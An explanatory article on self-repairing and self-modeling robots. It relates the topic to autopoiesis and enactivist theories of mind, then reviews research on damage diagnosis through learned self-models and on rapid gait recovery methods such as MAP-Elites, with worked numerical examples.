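# Self-repairing, self-modeling and self-healing robots, and whether repair is self-production

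## What self-repair means and why it matters to theories of mind

Self-repairing robots are machines that recover from damage to their own bodies with little or no human help. Engineers want them because damage often disables a robot until someone collects it and repairs it by hand, as *Fault Recovery Through Online Adaptation of Boolean Network Robots* notes. Philosophers and theoretical biologists are interested because one influential family of theories holds that a living thing is a system that makes itself, and that mind arises from this self-making. If so, a machine that maintains its own body might be partway between a tool and an organism. Whether it is depends on what happens when the machine breaks, and people use "self-repair" to mean at least three different things.

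Kano, Sato and colleagues (2017), in *A brittle star-like robot capable of immediately adapting to unexpected physical damage*, modelled a robot on the brittle star, a sea animal that usually has five flexible arms. When a brittle star loses some of its arms, it promptly coordinates the rest and escapes the predator. The robot is meant to adapt to losing an arm just as promptly, whereas conventional robots need more than several tens of seconds to compute a new way of moving. This is compensation, in which a machine regains a function, here locomotion, while its morphology (the shape of its body and the way the parts connect) stays damaged.

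Repair restores the damaged structure itself, whereas a robot that compensates well for damage may regain its speed while its body stays damaged. *Soft Self‐Healing Robot Driven by New Micro Two‐Way Shape Memory Alloy Spring* describes a crawling robot with a body of self-healing material. The researchers cut it through the middle with scissors, placed the halves together and left them for 24 hours at room temperature. The halves joined and the robot crawled again, but at 11.7 centimetres a minute, a little over half its original 21.6.

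Self-production goes further than either. A self-producing robot would make the missing arm from raw materials, and would also make the machinery that makes arms. A bacterium, for example, takes in sugar and other small molecules and uses them to build its outer membrane and its proteins, including the proteins that do the building. It does this all the time, whether or not it is injured.

Engineers divide the field somewhat differently. *Self-healing and self-repairing technologies*, by Frei, McWilliam and colleagues, reviewed work in software, materials, mechanics, electronics and refigurable robots, and proposed a common terminology. *Fault Recovery* separates fault tolerance, in which the desired behaviour continues despite the damage (a spare sensor takes over from a failed one), from fault recovery, in which a change to the robot or its controller restores the behaviour. The distinction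 is useful, but it is based on behaviour. A robot that adopts a limping gait and a robot that grows a new leg could both count as recovered, and the difference between them matters a good deal to the question of life.

### The cell and the car factory

Self-production is called autopoiesis in theoretical work, from the Greek for "self" and "making". The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the concept in the early 1970s as an account of what all living things have in common. *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (Maturana and Varela, 1980) defines an autopoietic machine as a network of processes that produce, transform and destroy components. Through their interactions, these components must keep regenerating the network that produced them. They must also make the network a distinct unit in space, with boundaries set by its own operation.

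A living cell fits this well. Its enzymes break down food and assemble new molecules, including more enzymes and fresh material for the membrane, which would otherwise decay. The membrane holds the enzymes close enough together for these reactions to continue.

A car factory turns steel and glass into cars. Its presses, welding arms and roof were made elsewhere, and when a welding arm wears out, the factory orders another. Maturana and Varela call such a system allopoietic because it produces something other than itself. Their own example was the car. A running car has many linked processes, but none of them makes pistons or tyres. Those parts are made by other processes, which are independent of how the car runs.

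The factory would still be allopoietic if it had an excellent maintenance department. Its mechanics could replace worn bearings before they failed and patch the roof after storms, and the factory might run for a century, but the bearings would still come from a supplier. On Maturana and Varela's account, an observer sets the boundary of an allopoietic machine by deciding what counts as its input and output, whereas an autopoietic machine marks out its own boundary as it produces itself. One could object that the factory, its suppliers, the steelworks and the workers perhaps form a larger system that does produce itself, but an observer would still have to draw that wider boundary.

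A standard taken from cells can be applied to robots because Maturana and Varela defined life by organization, that is, by the relations among the parts. They held that the nature of the parts is irrelevant so long as they can enter into those relations, so being made of metal or plastic does not rule a robot out. They also claimed that any physical system with the autopoietic organization is alive, and complained about critics who, shown an artificial system with the properties they had asked for, promptly think of new ones to require. By contrast, Beer writes in *A Factory that Makes Itself* that most scientific answers to "what is life?" list either the ingredients of living things or their typical characteristics, such as metabolism, growth and self-replication. A robot of steel and silicone fails a test based on ingredients.

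The demand for constant production is a problem for robots. A robot can spend a year on a shelf with its battery out and still be the same robot. In an autopoietic machine, the relations of production exist only while the processes run, so if the processes stop, the machine loses the organization that defines it. Repair, as engineers usually mean it, is an occasional event for an object that otherwise persists without having to do anything.

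Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, describe an autopoietic, or self-producing, machine as self-maintaining and self-repairing, and add that it may or may not be able to replicate. However, a machine can repair or replicate itself without being autopoietic. *Self-Concern Across Scales*, a paper on biologically inspired AI, makes this point about replicating robots, which build copies of themselves from materials that someone supplies. A self-producing machine would have to synthesize its own parts continuously, and according to the paper, no known robot can.

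### From self-making to mind

The life-mind continuity thesis holds that the organization of life is already the organization of mind, or at least that mind requires it. It is a central tenet of enactivism, a school that treats cognition as something an organism does with its body. *Pragmatic realism*, a recent paper on enactivism, uses the name "Mind-Life Continuity Thesis". In *Life and mind*, Thompson (2004) gives the strong version, that life and mind share a common pattern and the properties characteristic of mind are an enriched version of those fundamental to life. He also gives a blunter formulation from Maturana and Varela's theory, that living is cognition.

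Enactivists reason that because a self-producing system can stop existing if things go badly, some events are good for it and others bad. *The body social* quotes the philosopher Hans Jonas, who wrote that an organism's existence is "its own function, its own concern, its own continuous achievement". Thompson's example is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. The sugar is in the water whether or not anything eats it, but it counts as food only because of the bacterium's metabolism. Enactivists call this sense-making and see it as the simplest case of something mattering to someone.

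Many people reject the step. The philosopher Margaret Boden objects that "living is cognition" conflates cognition with mere adaptation. Thompson answers that by adaptation he means only the background condition of not having disintegrated, and that sense-making is the activity that keeps the organism in that condition. Enactivists also disagree about how much mind comes with life. According to *An enactive account of placebo effects*, most of them think that even a bacterium has a simple mode of awareness. Thompson, however, doubts that a single cell is conscious and thinks a subjective point of view probably requires a nervous system.

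If mind requires self-production, then a robot that does not produce itself has no mind, however intelligent its controller. If self-production is also enough for a minimal mind, even a very unintelligent machine could have one, provided it made and maintained itself in the right way. Self-repair is interesting in both cases because it is the closest robots seem to come to keeping themselves in existence. People who think that mind is a matter of information processing will not be persuaded, since on their view a program could think just as well in a body that technicians maintain.

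Varela (1997), in *Patterns of Life*, wrote that a main motive of artificial life research is to prove competing claims about life by building artificial living beings. Moreno, Etxeberria and Umerez (2008), in *The autonomy of biological individuals and artificial models*, judged that no artificial system was yet alive. They added that if people created a truly autonomous system, its being alive would matter more than its being artificial.

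### Five questions for a demonstration

A video of a robot pulling itself together after a fall is impressive, and says little about any of this. It helps to ask:

1. Who or what notices the damage?
2. Who or what decides what to do about it?
3. What does the process move, and what does it make?
4. Where do the material and the energy come from?
5. Who set the target form, the shape or state to which the process returns the body?

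The answers are often in a paper's methods section rather than its title. The soft robot that the researchers cut with scissors is called "self-healing" in the title and is said to heal "autonomically" in the text. Both terms fairly describe the material, which joined at room temperature without anyone heating it. But the robot contributed only the bond across the cut. The researchers knew about the damage because they had caused it, and they decided on the remedy, moved the halves and chose how to line them up.

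*Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024) describes machines that grow, in the words of its subtitle, "by consuming other machines". The robots consist of bar-shaped units with magnets at the ends, which link up into larger bodies and can drop a dead unit and pick up another. The units they take in are already finished, with their own motors and batteries. According to the results section, a human operator controlled the units through a keyboard in every physical experiment, sometimes by triggering a pre-programmed movement. The paper's definition of robot metabolism allows this. It forbids physical help from anything except robots built of the same components, and allows nothing in from outside except energy and robots or robot parts, but it doesn't require the robots to make their own decisions. The experiments are good evidence that such robots can physically assemble and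 swap parts, but they provide no evidence that the robots can work out when to do so.

A robot can sometimes keep working after damage even though nothing in it detects the fault. If it has redundant sensors, for example, it can lose one and carry on. Whether this is a weakness depends on the goal, because the robot is sturdy but does nothing that resembles an organism's response to injury.

The energy needed for self-healing is easy to overlook in a laboratory, where robots can run on mains power. *Toward Autonomous Self‐Healing in Soft Robotics*, a review of the field, points out that extra healing equipment either uses energy itself or adds weight that takes energy to carry, which is a serious problem for a robot without a cable. It suggests materials that heal without a trigger, or that are triggered by water, sunlight or air. Such a robot would depend less on people for energy, but it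 would still not make its own parts.

In most machines, a human designer specifies the target form, and repair succeeds when it restores the body to that form.

### The kinds of machine

The machines differ in which of these jobs they take over from people. Some take over diagnosis by using a self-model, an internal representation of their own body that lets them predict the effects of their actions. *Robot body self-modeling algorithm* summarizes the approach of Bongard and colleagues, in which the robot performs several actions and looks among a set of candidate self-models for the one that best explains its sensor readings. Once it has the right model, it can look for a way of moving that suits its current body. This compensates for the damage without repairing the broken part.

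Soft robots repair themselves through the chemistry of their materials. Their bodies can be made of polymers that rejoin after a cut, and conductive versions can restore a circuit or a sensing skin. Modular robots repair themselves on a larger scale. They are made of modules, standard units that can attach to and detach from one another, and they recover from damage by rearranging these units or adding new ones. In a robot swarm, the units need not be attached, and the group recovers its shape after damage.

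The last kind is the biohybrid robot, a machine built wholly or partly of living cells or tissue. *AI-Driven Control Strategies for Biomimetic Robotics* describes how Blackiston and colleagues made small robots called xenobots from the embryonic cells of a frog and cut them about halfway through with a scalpel. Cells moved towards the wound, the edges drew together, and within 15 minutes the body was closed and round again. Nobody held the edges in place, and who set the form the xenobot returned to is much less obvious than with a silicone crawler. A xenobot's cells also make their own proteins and membranes, so self-production certainly occurs inside the machine, but it is harder to say whether the xenobot as a whole produces itself.

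## Working out what body is left after damage

A walking robot's controller usually relies on a description of the robot's body, including the length of each leg, the positions of the joints and the weights of the parts. If a leg breaks off, the description is out of date, and the controller keeps sending commands to the missing leg. The robot can check whether each motor still responds on its data line, but Farghdani, Patel and Chhabra (2025), in *Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots*, point out that this finds only lost connections, and a motor can respond normally after the shin below it has broken off.

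A damaged robot can skip the diagnosis and try out movements until something works. *Automated Synthesis of Body Schema using Multiple Sensor Modalities* (Bongard, Zykov and Lipson, 2006) says this takes at least hundreds of real-world interactions. With a self-model, the robot can test most movements in simulation and needs only enough real ones to find out what its body is like now. The same three researchers described such a robot in *Science* in November 2006, and people working on self-models still compare their methods with it.

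### Choosing the most informative movement

The robot had four legs, eight motorized joints and two sensors that measured how far its body tilted. Sensors in the joints only confirmed that each motor had reached its target angle. The program was given the number of limbs, eight, but not how they were connected, and it allowed for any flat arrangement, including chains and branching trees. Peter Weiss, who covered the robot for *Science News*, puts the number of possible arrangements at about 100,000.

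The robot makes a random movement and records the resulting tilt. A search program then builds 15 candidate self-models, each a small simulated robot, and adjusts them until their simulated tilts come close to the recorded ones. Because different bodies can produce the same tilt from a single movement, the program next looks for a movement for which the candidates' predicted tilts differ as much as possible. The robot performs it, the program refits the candidates to everything recorded so far, and the cycle repeats. After 16 cycles, the program takes the most accurate candidate and searches in simulation for a gait that carries it as far as possible, a goal set by the designers. The physical robot then tries that gait.

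In an invented example of how the program chooses a movement, the robot may have lost part of its right foreleg, and three candidate models of its body remain. The robot can lean back or press down on that leg, and each model predicts the tilt that each movement would produce.

| Candidate body | Tilt if it leans back | Tilt if it presses on the leg |
|---|---|---|
| Lower leg whole | 20° | 2° |
| Lower leg half its length | 21° | 8° |
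| Lower leg missing | 22° | 17° |
| Variance of the predictions | 0.7 | 38 |

The measure of disagreement here is the variance, the average squared distance of the predictions from their mean. Leaning back tilts the body further, but a sensor error of a degree or two would hide the difference between the candidates, so the robot presses down instead. If the sensor reads 9°, the prediction for the half-length leg is off by one degree and the other two are off by seven and eight. In the next round the program might compare legs of 40, 50 and 60 per cent of the original length.

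To test whether choosing movements this way helps, the researchers compared the method with two simpler variants. In the first, the robot made 16 random movements and the program fitted its models to all the results at the end. In the second, the robot alternated between moving and modelling, as in the full method, but moved at random. Each of the three methods had 30 runs, with 16 movements and roughly 250,000 simulations per run. The full method found the correct connection pattern in 13 runs (43.3 per cent), the first variant in 7 (23.3 per cent) and the second in 8 (26.7 per cent).

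These results are modest, because the full method got the body wrong more often than right, and a gap of five or six runs in 30 could be due to chance. The results after damage are more convincing. The researchers removed the lower part of one leg and ran all three variants again. The damaged leg was 9.7 centimetres long. The full method's estimates of that length were off by 2.17 centimetres on average. The other two variants were off by 5.60 and 4.55 centimetres, and their errors varied far more from run to run.

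However, every run after the damage started from the best model of the intact robot. The researchers held that model's connection pattern fixed, so the program could change only the sizes of the limbs. The search through 100,000 arrangements was part of the earlier task of learning the intact body. After the injury, the program had the much narrower task of working out which limb had become shorter and by how much.

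In the laboratory, people can compare the model with the machine, but a robot on its own needs another way to tell a good run from a bad one. The researchers found a partial substitute in how much the candidate models still disagreed at the end of a run. Over 30 runs, the rank correlation between this disagreement and the model's true error was 0.425. A value of 1 would mean that sorting the runs by disagreement also sorted them by error, so 0.425 makes disagreement only a useful hint. They used it to pick the run whose model the robot would walk with. Thirty runs of 16 movements come to 480 movements, which is not obviously fewer than learning without a model would take, though the robot has to make them only once, while it is still intact.

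### Learning the body from data

Bongard's team used explicit simulations, with limbs and joints, because a person could look at one and see whether it was right. They also avoided neural networks, which learn a relationship from examples, because a network that had learned only to predict tilt could not predict how far a gait would carry the robot, so it would not have helped the robot walk. But someone has to write an explicit simulator and decide in advance what kinds of parts it may contain.

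Robert Kwiatkowski and Hod Lipson stopped using a hand-built simulator in 2019. *A Step Closer to Self-Aware Machines* (Evarts, 2019), Columbia University's own announcement of the work, describes an arm with four joints that moved at random and recorded about 1,000 trajectories of 100 points each. After less than 35 hours of training, the predictions of the network that served as its self-model matched the real arm to within about four centimetres. The arm could then pick up objects and drop them into a container every time if it corrected its position between steps, but only 44 per cent of the time if it relied on the self-model alone. The lower figure is the better measure of the self-model, since correction between steps hides the model's errors.

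The researchers then replaced one part of the arm with a deformed, 3D-printed one. The robot detected the change, retrained its model and went back to work with little loss of performance, according to Evarts, who gives no figure for the loss. Lipson has called self-modelling "a primitive form of self-awareness" in an interview with Columbia Engineering, but models of this generation predicted only fairly limited information about the body, such as the gripper's position. That is not enough in a crowded space, because the elbow may hit something even when the gripper is in the right place.

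In *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (2021), Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained a network to model the space that a whole robot arm takes up. Given a point in space and a set of joint angles, the network outputs the signed distance from that point to the robot's surface. A planner can query many points to check whether any part of the arm would touch an obstacle. The team collected the training data from a commercial arm, the WidowX 200, with five depth cameras around it. Recording 7,888 poses took about 17 hours, and training took about another day. The finished model was accurate to about one per cent of the workspace.

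The same model can help identify a fault. The cameras record the arm's present shape, and a program searches for the joint angles at which the self-model best reproduces that shape, then compares them with the commanded angles. When the team unplugged the data cable of one motor, the joint stayed at 90 degrees, and the inferred angle stayed near 90 whatever the command was. This pointed to a broken motor. When they fixed a plastic stick to the end of the arm, the inferred angles matched the commands even though the shape was wrong, which pointed to a change in the body itself. Chen and colleagues write that a single 3D observation is enough for this, but a rule that depends on an angle always being wrong would seem to need several. The model then needed 50 new observations and 8.13 minutes of retraining to match the changed arm.

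Five calibrated cameras would be hard to provide for a robot in a collapsed building. In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023) used a single colour camera, one metre from an arm with four joints. An arm turning in front of a fixed camera gives much the same views as a camera moving around a fixed arm. Using this equivalence requires information about how the base turns, so they wrote the rotations of the first two joints into the model and left the network to learn the rest. They collected 12,000 small images, used 10,000 for training and validation, and tested the model on the other 2,000. Its predictions matched the test images better than the closest stored images did. They measured its error in pixels because they had no direct way to measure the real arm's shape in three dimensions.

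To imitate damage, Hu and colleagues fitted the arm with a bent link. The camera images no longer matched the predictions, and retraining on new images reduced the mismatch. They tried this with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 images. The test showed a recovery only in the accuracy of the predictions. A robot needs accurate predictions before it can plan movements again, but they do not by themselves make a working arm. The setting also made the task easier. The arm was black and blue against a plain background, so a program could easily cut it out of the picture, and the camera stood on its own frame.

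### Diagnosis from the robot's own sensors

A walking robot cannot bring a camera stand with it, so Farghdani and colleagues took all their measurements from one cheap motion sensor in the body of a six-legged robot with three links in each leg. When the robot is undamaged, its body rocks by less than five degrees within any half-second. If it rocks more than that for two seconds, the program registers damage and starts searching for the cause.

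The program describes each possible body as a list of 18 digits, one per link, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. A leg that has lost its upper link has also lost everything below it, so each leg has only four possible states, and six legs give 4,096 possible bodies. The program starts with ten of these and simulates five seconds of walking for each. It keeps the half that best match the recorded roll, pitch and yaw (the body's rotations about its three axes), and makes new candidates by mixing and randomly altering the rest. Twenty rounds require at most about 200 simulated walks, compared with 250,000 simulations per run in 2006.

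The program identified the right legs in 16 of 18 tests and took about nine and a half minutes each time. It also found two damaged legs while the robot was walking on a slope covered in sand and rocks. Instead of removing legs, the researchers locked the links in positions that would not affect the limp, so the real robot still carried weight that the simulated one had lost.

Nine minutes is a long time for a soft robot, whose actuators (the parts that produce movement) may last only hours or minutes in continuous use. Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues (2026), in *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials*, found a much faster method for one kind of soft machine. An architected material gets its properties from a designed internal structure, in this case a plastic lattice rolled into a tube that lengthens when a motor twists it. Six of these tubes support a soft wrist, and a camera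 inside the wrist records how far it has bent. The self-model works out the forces and torques on the wrist from this bending.

A lattice makes damage easy to list. Each tube has 24 vertical struts and 21 horizontal ones that a blade could cut, and 9 zones that a flame could melt, which makes 54 places for damage. Before any test, the team recorded about six hours of data from intact, cut and burned tubes, and trained one network to compress the damage into three numbers and another to predict forces for a given kind of damage. From these they made a set of 30 representative damage states. After new damage, the program does not try to pick the correct state from the set. It predicts the force as a weighted sum,

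*F* = *a*₁*f*₁ + *a*₂*f*₂ + … + *a*₃₀*f*₃₀,

where each *f* is the force that one representative state would produce, and it finds the weights *a* that best fit the new readings. This is a standard least-squares problem, which a computer solves almost at once, and the networks themselves need no retraining.

For a single tube, the process took 37 seconds, including 30 seconds of data collection, and reduced the sensing error by an average of 87 per cent. The wrist needed 60 seconds of data and 4.5 seconds of computing. After adapting, its average error was 1.5 newtons in force and 0.074 newton-metres in torque, 49 per cent lower than with a model from a different state of the wrist. The team then mounted the wrist on an ordinary robot arm and had it slide along a curved surface by feel. When intact, the wrist kept contact for 85 per cent of the path. After the team burned one tube and cut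 another, it failed before the end, but once the model had adapted, the wrist again kept contact for 85 per cent of the path.

To adapt this quickly, the program has to compare its predictions with the true forces, which come from either a laboratory force sensor or a known weight that the robot picks up. The wrist was also passive in the sliding test, serving only as a sensor while the arm moved.

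Avtges and colleagues also glued cut tubes back together and found that their stiffness differed from the original by about nine per cent, with some tubes stiffer and others softer. A self-model can therefore become outdated after repair as well as after damage.

### How a diagnosis goes wrong

A search program can find only the kinds of damage that it can represent. In the foreleg example, suppose the leg is whole but its motor slips, and the tilt sensor still reads 9°. A program that cannot represent a slipping motor will still choose the half-length candidate. Further rounds may well bring the candidates closer to agreement on a shortened leg. Disagreement among candidates is the only warning sign that a robot on its own could use, and its fall would wrongly suggest that the model is good. Disagreement measures uncertainty only among the bodies that the program can represent, so it cannot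 show that the real body is not one of them.

Each of the later methods has a version of this limit. Farghdani and colleagues allow a link to be present or absent, so their program cannot describe a bent one, and they leave out faulty sensors. Chen and colleagues distinguish a broken motor from a changed shape but leave combinations of the two to future work. Retraining on images is less limited, since a network can learn many shapes that nobody listed. The weighted sum for the soft wrist is also less limited, because the real damage need not be among the 30 states as long as some mixture of them has the same effect. It coped with glued tubes, which the team had deliberately kept out of the training data.

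Different kinds of damage can also produce the same readings. The six-legged robot walks on two alternating groups of three legs. If it loses one leg, its body drops and twists much as it would after losing two legs from the same group, and slipping feet reduce the twist that might distinguish the two cases. The program correctly diagnosed only two of the four tests with a single missing leg. When leg 3 was missing, for example, its most frequent answer also included damage to leg 2, which was intact. It also gave identical answers when legs 3 and 4 had each lost one link and when they had each lost two, because the shortened legs often failed to reach the ground in either case. Farghdani and colleagues call the program conservative because it never missed a damaged leg, but a controller that acts on the diagnosis may stop using a healthy leg.

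More computing would not solve this, because the readings are the same for each candidate. The robot needs another sensor or a different movement, and the 2006 method was designed to find movements that separate the candidates. But Farghdani and colleagues kept to the normal gait to avoid damaging the robot further with exploratory movements. Avtges and colleagues similarly worry that a partly broken machine will probably deteriorate while a slow method is still gathering data. In the foreleg example, the most informative movement is to press down hard on a leg that may be cracked. A designer could make the program avoid movements that strain the body heavily, but the program would have to estimate the strain from the same candidate models that are in doubt.

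*Zero-Shot Adaptation to Robot Structural Damage via Natural Language-Informed Kinodynamics Modeling* (2026) presents an alternative to exploratory movement, in which a motion model receives a description of the damage in words. The model predicted the robot's path better than the models it was compared with, including one retrained on five and ten minutes of data from the damaged robot. This approach may suit a robot whose human operator can see the damage, but it is unclear where a robot on its own would get the description.

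So far these methods have mostly run on laboratory arms and small walkers. In *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, a survey of robots that keep learning after they leave the factory, Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026) observe that humanoid robots typically run on models that don't change once the robot is in use, even though its hardware wears out and breaks. They argue that these robots must keep their body models up to date. They also found that existing safeguards on self-updating robots largely overlook changes to the body, so there may be little to stop a wrong diagnosis from reaching the controller.

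## Getting a damaged body to move again

Without a diagnosis, a robot that learns to walk by trial and error usually takes a long time. Koos, Cully and Mouret (2013), in *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm*, list earlier learning experiments on legged robots that took between 20 minutes and 25 hours. Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, cut the time to about a minute by running most of the trials in simulation before the robot was damaged. *Nature* published the work in 2015, and later studies of damage recovery often build on it.

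### A map of gaits

The robot had six legs and 18 motors. Thirty-six numbers define a gait by setting how far each joint swings, when it swings and how long it stays up. The program sorts gaits by the share of time each leg spends on the ground, in steps of a quarter from 0 to 1. Five possible values for each of the six legs give 15,625 types of gait.

The program starts with 400 random gaits. It then picks a stored gait at random, changes some of its numbers and simulates five seconds of walking. The program keeps the new gait if its type has no entry yet, or if it goes further than the stored gait of that type. After 40 million rounds, which took two weeks on a 16-core computer, the map held the best known gait for each of about 13,000 types. Cully and colleagues call this procedure MAP-Elites.

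The map helps a damaged robot even though the simulated robot is intact. Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret (2016), in *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery*, explain the underlying assumption that a gait that hardly uses the left middle leg should work about equally well whether or not that leg is there. A six-legged robot has many such gaits. The map contains them because the program had to fill every type it could, including types that would be a strange choice for an intact robot.

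### One update by hand

The robot measures its own speed with a depth camera. If the speed drops past a threshold, which the user can set, the robot tries the gait with the highest predicted speed. A Gaussian process then revises the predictions for all the other gaits. This is a statistical model that carries each result over to similar cases, and the more similar two gaits are, the more of the result it carries over. The revised prediction for a gait *x* is

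μ(*x*) = *P*(*x*) + **k**ᵀ**K**⁻¹(**m** − **p**).

Here *P*(*x*) is the map's speed for gait *x*, **m** lists the speeds measured so far, and **p** lists the speeds the map predicted for those trials. The vector **k** holds the similarity of *x* to each gait already tried. The matrix **K** holds the similarities of those gaits to one another, with 0.001 added along the diagonal for measurement noise. It keeps two nearly identical trials from counting as two separate pieces of evidence. After a single trial, the formula reduces to the old prediction plus the similarity (divided by 1.001) times the prediction error for the gait tried.

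Cully and colleagues calculate the similarity of two gaits from the distance *d* between them, which is the square root of the summed squared differences in ground time. The similarity is (1 + *s* + *s*²/3)*e*⁻ˢ, where *s* = √5 *d*/0.4. It is 1 for identical gaits and near 0 for very different ones.

In an invented example, the robot has lost its left middle leg and the map holds three gaits. In gait A, each leg is on the ground half the time. Gait B differs only in that one rear leg is down three quarters of the time, so its distance from A is 0.25. In gait C, the left middle leg stays in the air and the other five are each down three quarters of the time, so its distance from A is 0.75. The robot tries A, which has the highest predicted speed in the map, 0.32 metres a second. It reaches only 0.10, so the prediction was 0.22 too high.

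| Gait | Predicted speed (m/s) | Similarity to A | Revised speed (m/s) | Revised speed plus bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| C | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.27 |

For B, the calculation is 0.30 − 0.75 × 0.22, or about 0.13. The robot has never tried B, but one bad trial of a similar gait moves B from second place to well behind C. The last column adds a bonus for uncertainty, equal to 0.05 times the standard deviation of the prediction, which makes the program more likely to choose gaits it has little data on. C has the highest total, so the robot tries it next.

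The search ends when the best measured speed is at least 90 per cent of the highest speed the program still predicts for any gait. After the first trial, the measured speed of 0.10 is far below 90 per cent of the predicted 0.22, so the robot continues. If C then reaches 0.21, the robot stops searching and walks with C, without the program having identified the missing leg.

### How well it worked

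Cully and colleagues tested the real robot 40 times in each of six conditions. They compared the gaits it found with a standard hand-designed gait, in which two groups of three legs take turns pushing. The table gives median speeds in metres per second.

| Condition | Standard gait | Gait found |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg at half its length | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
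| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to the tip of one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

In the four damaged conditions, the robot typically needed eight trials and 66 seconds. Only two of the 240 runs reached the limit of 20 trials. The paper emphasizes that the new gaits are three to seven times as fast as the standard gait on the same damaged robot, but the damaged robot barely moves with the standard gait. With the new gaits, it reached 53 to 75 per cent of the best speed the method found for the intact robot.

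The researchers also tested an eight-jointed arm that had to drop a ball into a bin. They jammed or offset its joints in 14 ways and ran each case 15 times. In 12 of the cases, the arm always got within five centimetres of the centre of the bin, usually in under half a minute. In the other two, it succeeded in only 60 and 80 per cent of runs. The movements that would have worked were too different from the intact arm's, and the map did not contain them. More trials would not have helped much, because the program can only choose among stored movements.

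In a further experiment, in simulation, the researchers removed each leg in turn and allowed 17 trials. The full method reached 0.26 metres a second. Picking gaits from the map at random and keeping the best reached 0.21, whereas a Gaussian process searching the 36 numbers directly, without a map, reached 0.04. Most of the recovery therefore comes from having thousands of good and varied gaits ready in advance, though choosing the trials cleverly also helps.

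### Learning without a reset

Most learning methods for robots assume that someone puts the robot back where it started after each trial. A robot in a damaged building has nobody to do this, and a gait worth trying in an open room is a bad choice in front of a wall. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues therefore changed the map to predict where each movement will take the robot and which way it will then face. The map has roughly 1,500 entries, each a three-second movement of a six-legged robot. After each movement, Gaussian processes correct the predictions, and a planner simulates many sequences of movements to find one that reaches the target without hitting anything. The robot makes the first movement of that sequence and plans again, so it learns while carrying out its task.

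The researchers removed the right middle leg of a real robot and had it walk to a series of targets about 2.8 metres apart in two arenas, one with an obstacle in the middle. With learning, the robot needed a median of 13 movements per target in one arena and 18 in the other. With the same map and planner but no learning, it needed 28 and 25. The researchers did only five runs in each arena. In simulations with three kinds of leg damage, the robot recovered 52 to 80 per cent of its original ability, measured by the number of movements it needed.

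The robot still relied on a motion-capture system to track its position, and its program was given the obstacle's position beforehand. Planning could take most of a minute between three-second movements. Later work made this kind of recovery faster by building maps in layers, so that the robot can also adapt by changing the secondary behaviours that make up a movement. In *Online Damage Recovery for Physical Robots with Hierarchical Quality-Diversity* (2022), a real six-legged robot in a maze task adapted to damage faster with such a map than with the other methods tested.

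In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) of the robotics company Skild AI used neither the map nor the search. They trained a single neural network to control a huge variety of randomly generated simulated robots. The network receives no description of the body and has to infer how to move from the past several seconds of experience, including any falls. When the team locked one knee of a real four-legged robot, which they had not done in training, the robot kept walking on its other three legs. In simulation, the network scored 0.96 out of 1 on ten intact robots that were not in its training. A network that received a description of each body but had a much shorter memory scored 0.78. Experience of how a body responds may therefore help a controller more than a specification of that body, although this comparison did not include broken robots.

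### Two studies from October 2026

Zhang (2026), in *Nine Trials to Recover*, asked how well a robot can recover without stored gaits. The robots are simulated soft bodies on a flat five-by-five grid of cells, some of which expand and contract rhythmically. A gait is the timing of these cells, and the damage leaves a fifth of them stuck at their neutral size. The program tries three random changes to the original gait, each larger than the last, and then uses a Gaussian process to choose six more. If all nine trials are worse than the original gait, the robot keeps the original.

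Zhang developed the method on 75 bodies and tested it on 75 new ones, with two patterns of damage for each body, counting only the worse of the two results. The method improved 69 of the 75 new bodies, and the average gain was 0.51 metres of travel, or about five cell widths. Its average score, which closely tracks metres travelled, was 0.31 higher than that of random search and 0.23 to 0.26 higher than those of three other standard search methods. It scored 0.10 higher than another method that also uses a Gaussian process, but that difference could be due to chance (95 per cent interval −0.11 to 0.25). Learning from a statistical model therefore clearly helps within nine trials, but the choice between these models matters less.

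*Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (Kim, 2026) studies a simulated six-legged robot that loses all or the lower part of a leg, or has a leg lock in place. Because a gait can look good in a short trial and then deteriorate, the program learns before any test to predict how gait quality changes, by running gaits for 12 short segments and a final three seconds. After damage, it tries up to ten gaits from a set of 24, for at most 1.5 seconds each, without resetting the robot. Because a failed trial leaves the robot in a bad position for the next one, Kim's program subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, whereas Cully and colleagues add a bonus.

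Kim scored gaits from 0 to 1 on speed, straightness, energy use and stability, relative to the intact robot. Over 108 tasks, Kim's final gaits scored 0.106 higher than those from a baseline modelled on Cully's method (95 per cent interval 0.065 to 0.150), and very poor final gaits were 27.8 percentage points less common. Kim's gaits scored only 0.086 higher than those of a robot that kept its old gait, which implies that the baseline did slightly worse than not adapting at all. This is weak evidence about Cully's original method, which had 13,000 varied gaits to choose from, because Kim's baseline had only 24, all variations on the best gait for the intact robot.

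Kim's program receives the type of damage and the affected leg as input, and the baseline does not, so part of the advantage may come from this information. When the robot had lost all or part of a leg, Kim's program usually stopped after one trial, which suggests that a good first guess helped more than learning did. Scores in those cases remained low.

Both studies use only simulation and leave out damage detection. Zhang's benchmark also supplies a list of the failed cells and resets the body after every trial. Neither is yet evidence that a real robot would recover as well from unknown damage on its own.

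### Compared with building a self-model

The number of trials does not clearly favour either route. Bongard's robot made about 15 test movements, and Cully's typically walked eight times. But a tilt of the body is a smaller test than five seconds of walking, and Farghdani and colleagues' program needed no special movements. Koos and colleagues compared Bongard's algorithm with their own on a six-legged robot. Their algorithm, a precursor of the gait map, learns to avoid behaviours that turn out differently on the real robot than in simulation. It found consistently better gaits, using 25 tests and 20 minutes in total.

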